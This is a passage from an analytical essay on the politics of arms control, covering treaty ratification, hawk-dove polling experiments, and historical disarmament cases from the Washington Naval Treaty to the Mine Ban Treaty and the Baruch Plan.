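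The Senate record compiled by Kreps and colleagues fits the idea that doves have a harder time. The last column gives the share of voting Republicans who supported each treaty.

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | 98% |
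| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 32% |

Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START are the most useful pair to compare, because both limited deployed long-range warheads and they came only eight years apart. The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own, yet no senator voted against it. When Obama sent New START to the Senate, he promised $80 billion to modernise the American nuclear arsenal, and he raised this to about $85 billion over ten years after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he had mainly sought, still refused to back the treaty, and the administration had to turn to another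 Republican, Bob Corker. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, recalled that legislators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". Obama's reputation cannot explain the whole difference, because senators also had more reason to doubt Russia after it invaded Georgia in 2008, and American politics had become more partisan.

Carter came close to winning Senate approval for SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range weapons, by agreeing to spend more on defence. Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence, offered his support if the defence budget grew by 4 to 5% in real terms, rather than the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty. Richard Nixon had also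 made concessions for SALT I, an earlier agreement limiting such weapons, including money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been determined to take these steps anyway.

The premium makes a treaty more feasible but less effective. If a president secures a cut in one kind of weapon by spending more on others, total military effort falls by less than the treaty implies, and may not fall at all.

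### Services, contractors and towns

Nixon made those two concessions to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who had raised their demands at the last minute. Kreps and colleagues treat the Chiefs' support as necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. Carter won their support before the Senate's hearings on SALT II but still had to bargain with Nunn.

Companies and regions also earn money from weapons. The US Air Force keeps its long-range land-based missiles in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and parts of two neighbouring states, and senators from the region have long worked together to protect them. If the government closed a missile base, one town would lose a large share of its jobs, while each taxpayer would save only a little. The town therefore has much more reason to lobby than taxpayers elsewhere do.

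Kreps and colleagues observe that few interest groups take part in fights over arms-control treaties, and that most of those that do are ideological. One likely reason is that these treaties threatened few jobs. New START, for example, did not require either side to destroy the warheads it withdrew, and it came with $85 billion of work for laboratories and manufacturers. Its ratification is therefore a poor guide to how contractors and towns that depend on missile bases would respond to the abolition of nuclear weapons, which would close weapons programmes altogether.

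### Do hawks pay less with voters?

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a fierce anti-communist of being soft. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested this idea in a survey of a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents were asked to imagine a president in 2027, at a time of high tension with China in the Arctic. The survey randomly varied the president's party and whether he was a hawk or a dove. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and half that he had left things as they were.

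The gesture toward China was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. In an article for a general audience, Mattes and Weeks (2018) report that it raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded warmly, the hawk gained approval, but the dove was still less popular than if he had done nothing. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

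The president in this experiment gave something up without a promise in return, so the losses are probably larger than for a treaty with matching cuts. Most voters also know much less about a real treaty than the respondents knew about this invented crisis. Shortly before the vote on New START, the Pew Research Center found that a majority of Americans supported it, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. For treaties that most voters know little about, a president has more to fear from a few well-informed senators than from the public.

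Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that a rival country may respond less favourably to a conciliatory offer when it comes from a hawk, which could offset some of what the hawk gains at home.

### Support for a goal and support for its price

Advocates of disarmament often cite polls in which most people favour it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) examined how well such support survives criticism. The survey asked 1,219 Americans whether their country should join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons for its members. Some respondents first read an argument against joining of the kind US officials use, while others read a "group cue" that appealed to what other people thought.

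Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, re-ran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. Support fell by 19.1 percentage points among people who read that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification, and by 17.0 points among those who read that the United States needed nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers. The group cue reduced support by 10.4 points, and the argument that the ban would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced it by 8.4. Each estimate could be off by about nine points in either direction, so the evidence that the arguments reduced support is stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

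Among respondents who read no criticism, about 58% of men and 72% of women supported joining. A single argument about enforcement or security would therefore turn a majority of roughly 65% into a minority. The messages made respondents less willing to accept this way of getting rid of nuclear weapons, but none changed their dislike of the weapons in general. In a real campaign, supporters would answer the criticisms, so the lasting effect might be smaller.

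Public support for climate agreements also depends on their terms. In experiments that Bechtel and Scheve published in 2013, people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compared agreements that differed in cost, participation and penalties for missing targets. Support fell as the cost rose, and was higher when more countries joined and when a country that missed its target faced a small penalty. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, which applies this approach to pandemic agreements, calls the effects of such features strong. US senators showed a similar concern about participation in 1997, when they voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries.

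People also care about how a government divides the cost. *Limiting support for environmental policies* reports experiments on carbon taxes, including one in which 1,398 Americans read about a tax that was costly, ineffective, unfair or none of these. Unfairness reduced support more than cost or ineffectiveness did. A government asking for sacrifices might therefore gain more support by dividing them more fairly than by making them slightly smaller.

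Poll questions about a goal usually mention no drawbacks, and respondents can assume that rivals will do their part. In autumn 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 US adults and found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI either altogether or until somebody had proved it safe and controllable. That is evidence of unease, and a politician who proposed limits would start with a sympathetic audience. But the poll doesn't show how many of the 64% would still support a limit if it meant slower economic growth, or if they heard that Chinese laboratories were carrying on. To find out, pollsters would have to include those drawbacks in the question and test opponents' arguments, as Herzog and colleagues did for nuclear weapons.

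### Leaders who do not face voters

Nearly all these experiments took place in democracies, but neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin has to win a competitive election. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the advantage shifts from hawks to doves in autocracies. A hawk reassures voters because they know less about the rival than their leader does. In an autocracy, the people who might remove a leader are usually senior officials who know a great deal about foreign affairs, so they need less reassurance. Whether the leader wants a deal matters more, and doves want one more often.

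Goldfien tests this on two pairs of former enemies. Ronald Reagan, a hawk, made peace with Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove, and Israel's hawkish prime minister Menachem Begin did the same with Egypt's president Anwar Sadat. Egypt and Israel were neighbours fighting over the Sinai Peninsula, while the superpowers had no such border dispute. Sadat also had far more personal power than Gorbachev, who answered to a party elite. Despite these differences, in both cases the elected hawk could win support at home for an agreement, and the autocratic dove was free to make bold offers. But both cases had the same pairing and ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often autocratic doves fail. Goldfien's brief comparison of two other leaders adds a case without a treaty. In the 1990s Israel signed a peace treaty with Jordan's dovish King Hussein, but not with Syria's hawkish president Hafez al-Assad.

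If Goldfien is right, the American figures are a poor guide to how much a concession would hurt Xi or Putin at home. Either could probably accept a treaty that an American president could never get through the Senate, and the main obstacle would be his own view of whether it served him. But an autocrat who misjudges the politics can face assassination or a coup. Islamist soldiers whose grievances included Sadat's peace with Israel assassinated him in 1981. Gorbachev's defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against him in 1991, although their main aim was to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up.

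The autocrat's freedom also makes his promises less reassuring. If he can sign a treaty without anyone's consent, he can abandon it the same way, and so can his successor.

### When politics at home is unsettled

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval can make arms control possible. When a country changes leaders or faces mass protests, its rivals become less sure that its old policies will continue. Rivals that had been certain the country would cheat may then be more willing to negotiate.

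Vaynman distinguishes two routes to an agreement. Rivals that expected the worst of each other may take a risk on a treaty, but only with intrusive inspections. Governments that had trusted each other may replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring, as a hedge. The invented figures below show how both can follow from the same calculation. A state gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring, 6 with self-reporting and 2 with inspections. In either case, self-reporting subtracts a further 0.5 and inspections subtract a further 2, partly because they expose secrets. Having no agreement is worth 0.

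| Chance that the rival will comply | No monitoring | Self-reporting | Inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | Informal understanding |
| 70% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | Agreement with self-reporting |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Agreement with inspections |
| 10% | −8.0 | −4.9 | −2.8 | No agreement |

A fall in trust from 90% to 70% leads fairly friendly states to make a written agreement, and a rise from 10% to 50% leads enemies to make one. Enemies only have to stop being sure of each other's bad faith, which they can do without becoming friends.

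Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, which is less than one a year. In an earlier dissertation, Vaynman (2014) analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest both made them more likely, after allowing for other causes. The dissertation's main case study is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about how much verification to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to co-operate. Gorbachev's advisers had meanwhile been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, and it included intrusive inspections.

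Gorbachev created uncertainty, but he also wanted an agreement, which Goldfien emphasises. An equally unpredictable new Soviet leader who preferred to keep building missiles might have raised the same doubts in Washington and signed nothing. The case therefore fits Vaynman's theory but does not show how much of the result came from American doubts and how much from Gorbachev's aims. Upheaval can also hurt a treaty's chances at home, as Obama found when the 2010 elections meant he had to concede more to get New START ratified.

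Putin is 74 and Xi is 73, so both Russia and China may have new leaders within the next decade or so. Vaynman's findings suggest that such a change could allow agreements that look hopeless now, even if nobody knows at first what the new leader wants. Other governments could make better use of the opportunity if they had already worked out what to offer and how to check compliance. American and Soviet negotiators, for example, began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, four years before Gorbachev came to power.

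## When have states given up weapons, and what did they get in return?

States have scrapped battleships, missiles and poison gas, and South Africa destroyed a small nuclear arsenal that it had built itself. Common explanations for such decisions are that the weapon had lost its value, the state had found another source of security, the terms favoured the state, or the state received a large payment.

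| Case | What states gave up | What they received | How others checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, built and half-built | Limits on rivals' fleets and Pacific bases | Exchange of data, no inspectors | 1923 to 1936 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2,692 American and Soviet missiles | Removal of the rival's missiles | Inspections for 13 years | 1988 to 2019 |
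| South Africa, 1990–91 | Six bombs and a part-built seventh | An end to isolation, no direct payment | International inspectors, afterwards | Still holds |
| Ukraine, 1994–96 | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads | Reactor fuel, aid, promises to respect its borders | Transfer to Russia, then inspection of civilian sites | Ukraine has kept its side; Russia broke its promise in 2014 |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges, a bomb design, chemical weapons | An end to sanctions | American, British and international experts | Nuclear part still holds; hidden gas shells found in 2011 |
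| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Over 72,000 tonnes of declared agents | The same duty on other members | Inspectors watched the destruction | In force, with violations |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Germ weapons | The same duty on other members | No inspections | In force; the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | The same duty on other members, but not on Russia | Members' own reports | In force; five members left in 2025 and 2026 |

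### Arms control for advantage

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue when they limit weapons. The first is disarmament, which also weakens the industries and habits of mind behind the weapons. The second is stability, which means restricting weapons that benefit whoever attacks first. The third is advantage, which means using a treaty to keep your own country ahead. Maurer suggests that a rival might sign a treaty of this third kind because it is deceived, because its leader needs a success at home, because the two sides expect different futures, or because each gains an advantage in a different place.

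The Washington Naval Treaty is his example of different advantages. In 1921 the United States had 15 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) under construction and had already spent $330 million on them, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap all 15 and some older ships if Britain and Japan also made cuts. According to The Spectator (1921), Hughes's plan would have disposed of 66 ships.

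The final text of the Washington Naval Treaty (printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship for ten years. They had six months to make most of the ships due for scrapping unusable in war, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

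Japan's naval planners had wanted at least 70% of American strength, but the treaty gave them 60%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for the freeze on Pacific bases. American code-breakers read Japanese cables during the talks, which helped Hughes's team learn what Japan would need in exchange, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval treaties.

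Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The 15 unfinished American ships came to 618,000 tons, and the 18 that the United States kept came to about 500,000. If the United States had completed them all, Japan would have needed about 670,000 tons to reach even 60% of the American total, more than twice what it kept under the treaty. But Congress might never have paid to finish them. Senator William Borah was already trying to stop battleship construction by cutting the navy's budget. So each government gave up something it might not have been able to afford and restrained a rival in return.

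Compliance was easy to check because a battleship is enormous and takes years to build. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but it required governments to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship and how big it would be. Spending fell, but competition continued in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, pushed it through over his navy's objections. He was shot soon afterwards and later died of his wounds, and opponents of the treaties drove supporters of the treaties out of the navy's senior posts.

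Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. In its note to the United States, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, it demanded an end to the whole system of naval ratios. By then Japan had conquered Manchuria, and many of its officers regarded anything less than equality as a humiliation. The Naval Institute's history also cites a change in economic thinking. In the 1920s, politicians had thought that cutting spending on warships would make their countries richer, but by the mid-1930s they were finding that such spending revived employment and growth. American and British leaders did little to save the treaty because they expected to win a naval arms race against Japan.

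The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, had supporters with different aims. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, thought American defences would be much better than Soviet ones and wanted a dozen sites. But the Senate approved the first two in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Laird then supported a strict limit, since it would hold the Soviet Union to the number that Congress was willing to pay for. State Department officials wanted a strict limit because they thought missile defences were dangerous whoever owned them. Maurer argues that the treaty satisfied both groups because it gave the officials immediate restrictions and let Laird's side keep options for later, including research and a right to withdraw. The United States used that right in 2002.

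The Americans, at least, gave up little under this treaty at the start, because Congress would not have funded many more sites anyway. That made the treaty easier to accept, but supporters like Laird had no reason to keep it once Congress became willing to pay for them.

### The missiles that came back

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union and its successors destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, 1,846 to 846, according to figures published by the Acronym Institute. Both sides finished by the June 1991 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists counts 749 American inspections and 554 Soviet or Russian ones by June 1994, a degree of access that Moscow had refused for decades.

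Moscow may have accepted the treaty because it got more from it than the totals suggest. The treaty removed American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the missiles Gorbachev gave up mostly threatened America's allies and posed little danger to the American mainland. Another possibility Maurer lists, and some observers believe, is that Gorbachev was politically weak and needed an agreement. Both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads and could still destroy each other.

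The United States may not have meant its proposal to succeed. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Ronald Reagan to propose a total ban in 1981 partly because the administration had to seem interested in arms control to win money for new weapons. Gorbachev agreed to the ban six years later, to general surprise.

*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) uses the treaty as evidence that rivals can reach agreements when relations are bad and old violations remain unresolved. The Soviet Union was then breaching the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and did not address the violation until 1989. The paper is right about the violations, but its point about bad relations is weaker, because talks failed in the tense early 1980s and succeeded only after Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy.

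The treaty looked worse to Russia as time passed because it left China and other countries near Russia free to build the same missiles. Russia's defence minister sounded out Washington about leaving as early as March 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019. Perkovich argues that a party will be tempted to cheat or leave when the military balance shifts against it, so the others may need to adjust their own forces if they want the limits to last.

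Both sides are now acquiring such weapons again. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, as PeaceLink's *Il ritorno degli euromissili* recounts. In July 2026 Germany agreed to buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Bulleri's *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA* (2026). The 443 American cruise missiles destroyed under the treaty were a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk.

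### Weapons that had lost their value

South Africa's white-minority government secretly built six atomic bombs and began a seventh. It feared Soviet-backed forces in the region and planned to reveal the bombs in an emergency to frighten Western governments into helping. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He ordered officials to dismantle the bombs, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in July 1991. He did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to reconstruct the programme's history from records, interviews and uranium measurements.

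South Africa was not paid to give up its nuclear weapons, but its leaders hoped that doing so would end the country's isolation. They may also have wanted to keep the bombs from the Black-majority government they expected to succeed them. The commitment problem was mild because no strong enemy remained to exploit South Africa's weakness. Although the case is good evidence that a state can reverse a nuclear programme, it gives little reason to expect a state that feels threatened to do so.

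The Chemical Weapons Convention banned poison gas, which had already lost much of its value to the largest powers. Troops with masks and protective suits can fight through it, and the United States and Russia, which held more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks, also had nuclear weapons. Members finished destroying those stocks in July 2023, when the United States eliminated its last munitions. The original deadline was 2007, and the delay was due more to cost and local safety concerns than to any wish to keep the gas. Israel has never ratified the convention, and Egypt and North Korea have never joined, so it does not bind some of the states with the most dangerous neighbours.

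The convention works less well against weapons that states do not declare. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later used sarin again. Perkovich adds that Russia has used chemical weapons in assassinations. Egel and Vaynman observe that Syria's violations did not lead to a wave of chemical attacks by other states. This is reassuring, but it may be partly because most armies have little desire for these weapons.

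A weapon can lose its value for one rival but not for another, as happened with biological weapons. Nixon renounced them in 1969, before any treaty required it, because they were slow and unpredictable and the United States could rely on its nuclear forces. The United States also stood to gain from a ban, since germ weapons might have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten its cities. Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon created Biopreparat, an organisation that hid military work inside civilian laboratories and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

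The United States kept its side of the bargain for two decades without being attacked. It could do so because it didn't need the weapon it had given up, and this experience would have been a poor reason to trust the Soviet Union to comply with a ban on nuclear weapons.

### What money can buy

Payment worked best after the Soviet Union collapsed and left a large arsenal to governments that could barely pay their soldiers. In 1991 the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme paid for equipment to cut up missiles, blow up silos and guard nuclear material. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

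In a second arrangement, Russia agreed in 1993 to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from warheads, enough for about 20,000 of them, and sell it as fuel for American nuclear power plants. By the last delivery, in 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion, or roughly $850,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. For much of that time the fuel generated around a tenth of America's electricity. The $17 billion was a fifth of what Barack Obama promised for nuclear weapons work to get New START through the Senate, and American power companies would have had to buy fuel anyway.

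Moscow had already agreed to deep cuts in its forces, so these payments did not persuade it to disarm, but they let it carry out the cuts faster and more safely. The uranium sale also made the cuts harder to reverse, because Russia could not put the diluted fuel back into warheads without enriching it again. The money mattered less as Russia grew richer and more hostile, and in 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement in its existing form. The United States could hardly buy restraint from China in this way.

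Payment was part of Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range warheads and many shorter-range ones were on Ukrainian soil. Moscow held the launch codes, though Ukraine might eventually have taken control of some of the weapons. Ukraine also lacked the factories to maintain them for long, and keeping them would have antagonised Russia and the United States while its economy was collapsing. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the long-range warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel. The United States advanced Russia $60 million from their uranium deal to help cover the cost, and gave Ukraine separate aid for dismantling its missiles.

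Ukraine also wanted security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had given up warheads it could not easily get back in exchange for a promise that Russia could break at any time.

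The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Events have made this argument look stronger, but it holds only if Ukraine could have gained control of the warheads without provoking an attack or losing Western support. Ukraine did not have a working deterrent when it gave up the warheads, only the chance of developing one.

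Libya also gave up the chance to build a nuclear weapon. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but much of the equipment was still in crates and Libya was years from a bomb. In October 2003, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed him how much they knew. In return, the United States ended its sanctions and Libya regained normal diplomatic relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and rebels killed him. Libya's new government then discovered that he had secretly kept some shells filled with mustard gas.

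A generous offer can also fail. In 1994 the United States and its partners promised North Korea two nuclear power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea, in turn, complained that the reactors were years behind schedule. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

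### Restraint under threat

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a good test of whether states keep their commitments when danger returns, because its members accepted the ban whether or not their enemies did. Russia never joined. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, and Poland finished destroying its stock in 2016, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both countries decided to leave, as did Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All five border Russia. They gave formal notice between June and August 2025, which began a six-month waiting period, according to Abramson (2026) in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The Baltic states were out by the end of December, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland left in February.

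Polish politicians argued that mines had proved their worth. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had used almost three million mines near its border and had significantly delayed the Russians, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. She added that if war came, there would be mines on Polish soil anyway, and the only question was whose they would be. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's deputy defence minister said his country would lay its mines only if a Russian attack seemed likely.

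This evidence is unusually clear because the states, the treaty and the weapon stayed the same while the threat grew. It also suggests that an alliance is not always enough to sustain restraint, since all five states that left are NATO members. Norway is also a NATO member that borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty. Its border is short and far to the north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 km long, and Norway's government may have given more weight to the harm that mines do to civilians.

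The treaty did slow the five down. Finland's prime minister recommended leaving in April 2025, so nearly three years will have passed before the new factories start work. In that time a government might reconsider, or an enemy might attack. The delay is therefore valuable to supporters of the ban, but it is also why a frightened state would hesitate to destroy its stocks in the first place.

The treaty does not allow a country to withdraw during a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that this was not allowed either. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has nevertheless made and used new mines, including types that drones can drop. The Washington treaty of 1922 was more realistic, because it let a country at war suspend most of its obligations after giving notice. A ban without such a clause sounds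 stronger, but the mine ban did not stop Ukraine when it was fighting for its survival.

The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined. The five departures did not cause those casualties, but they make it harder for campaigners to argue that no responsible army needs antipersonnel mines.

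### Were these the easy cases?

Successful cases of disarmament may mostly involve weapons that their owners hardly wanted. In a hypothetical set of 100 weapons programmes, 20 matter little to their owners and 80 matter a great deal. If half of the first group disarm but only 2% of the second, 10 of the roughly 12 cases of disarmament will involve weapons that mattered little. A researcher who looked only at the successes might conclude that inspections or money had caused the disarmament. Applying the 50% rate to a highly valued arsenal would overestimate the chance that its owner gives it up by a factor of 25.

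South Africa no longer faced the enemy it had built its bombs to deter, Ukraine did not control the warheads on its soil, and Libya had no bomb. Under the Washington and INF treaties, serious rivals did give up weapons that their admirals and generals valued, but they kept large fleets or thousands of other warheads. In none of these cases did a state give up its main means of defence, fully under its own control, while a strong enemy still threatened it.

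The loss of a weapon's value therefore best explains the complete surrenders. Advantage explains the partial bargains between rivals, which tend to end because the parties' estimates of who is ahead change. Payment helped when the recipient was poor and already half willing. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and the reasoning could be circular if we infer that a weapon had little value from the fact that its owner gave it up. The mine ban helps with this problem because Finland and Poland thought they could manage without mines in 2012 but not in 2025, and the main thing that had changed was Russia's behaviour.

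During the Cold War, several European countries dropped their nuclear ambitions in return for American guarantees and a share in NATO's nuclear planning, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *The bear with the bomb*. Such guarantees are harder to judge as a source of security because their successes are easy to overlook. These countries never built a bomb, so they appear in no list of disarmament treaties. Their guarantees were much stronger than the assurances Ukraine received, which were only a signed document, because American troops on their territory would have been caught up in any war.

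### What other governments learned from Ukraine and Libya

In March 2011, while NATO was bombing Gaddafi's forces, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. When the American national security adviser John Bolton recommended a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials reacted furiously. But North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell, so Libya's experience strengthened its argument for a policy it already had.

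Ukraine's experience has drawn wider attention. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to give up the warheads, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. In recent polls, around 70% of South Koreans have favoured having their own nuclear arsenal, although pollsters seldom mention the sanctions that might follow. So far no government has built a bomb because of what happened to Ukraine. Egel and Vaynman make a similar point about North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not lead many other states to follow. Building a bomb is slow and expensive, and it may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.

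Perkovich remarks that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to leave them. In 2018, for example, the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although Iran was complying. A leader who compares these cases may decide that no great power's promise can be relied on after the weapons are gone, and so may ask for a stronger guarantee in exchange, such as foreign troops or a formal alliance.

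Even those guarantees now look less certain. The United States has said it intends to withdraw some of its forces from Europe, and nine European countries are holding formal talks with France about nuclear deterrence. Poland, which left the mine ban in February, is one of the nine.

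## Why have nuclear-armed states not abolished their weapons?

Governments have discussed abolishing nuclear weapons since 1946. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts, and each can still destroy the other, so the warheads they scrapped had added little to their security. Abolition would be different because each state would lose its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

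### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, offered to give them up. In the speech printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would take control in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the whole system was working, with penalties in place.

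Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse sequence. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would first sign a ban and destroy their bombs within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

Each proposal created a commitment problem because it required the other side to take the first risk. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. It had just sent most of its soldiers home, and it regarded the bomb as its answer to the large Soviet army in Europe. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and stopped its bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Even after the plan's last stage, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not.

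The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about how to punish violators. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto action against a violator. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto because most members of the United Nations were politically closer to the United States. Removing the veto would have settled less than Baruch hoped, because punishing a great power could have meant war however the Security Council voted. The veto was still an issue in 2009. In a debate on abolition that year, which Perkovich and Acton summed up in *What's Next?*, Mexico's former president Ernesto Zedillo argued that abolition would reach a dead end without reform of the veto.

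The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the plan hopeless. Better terms might not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb project, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American weapons.

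### The Reykjavik summit

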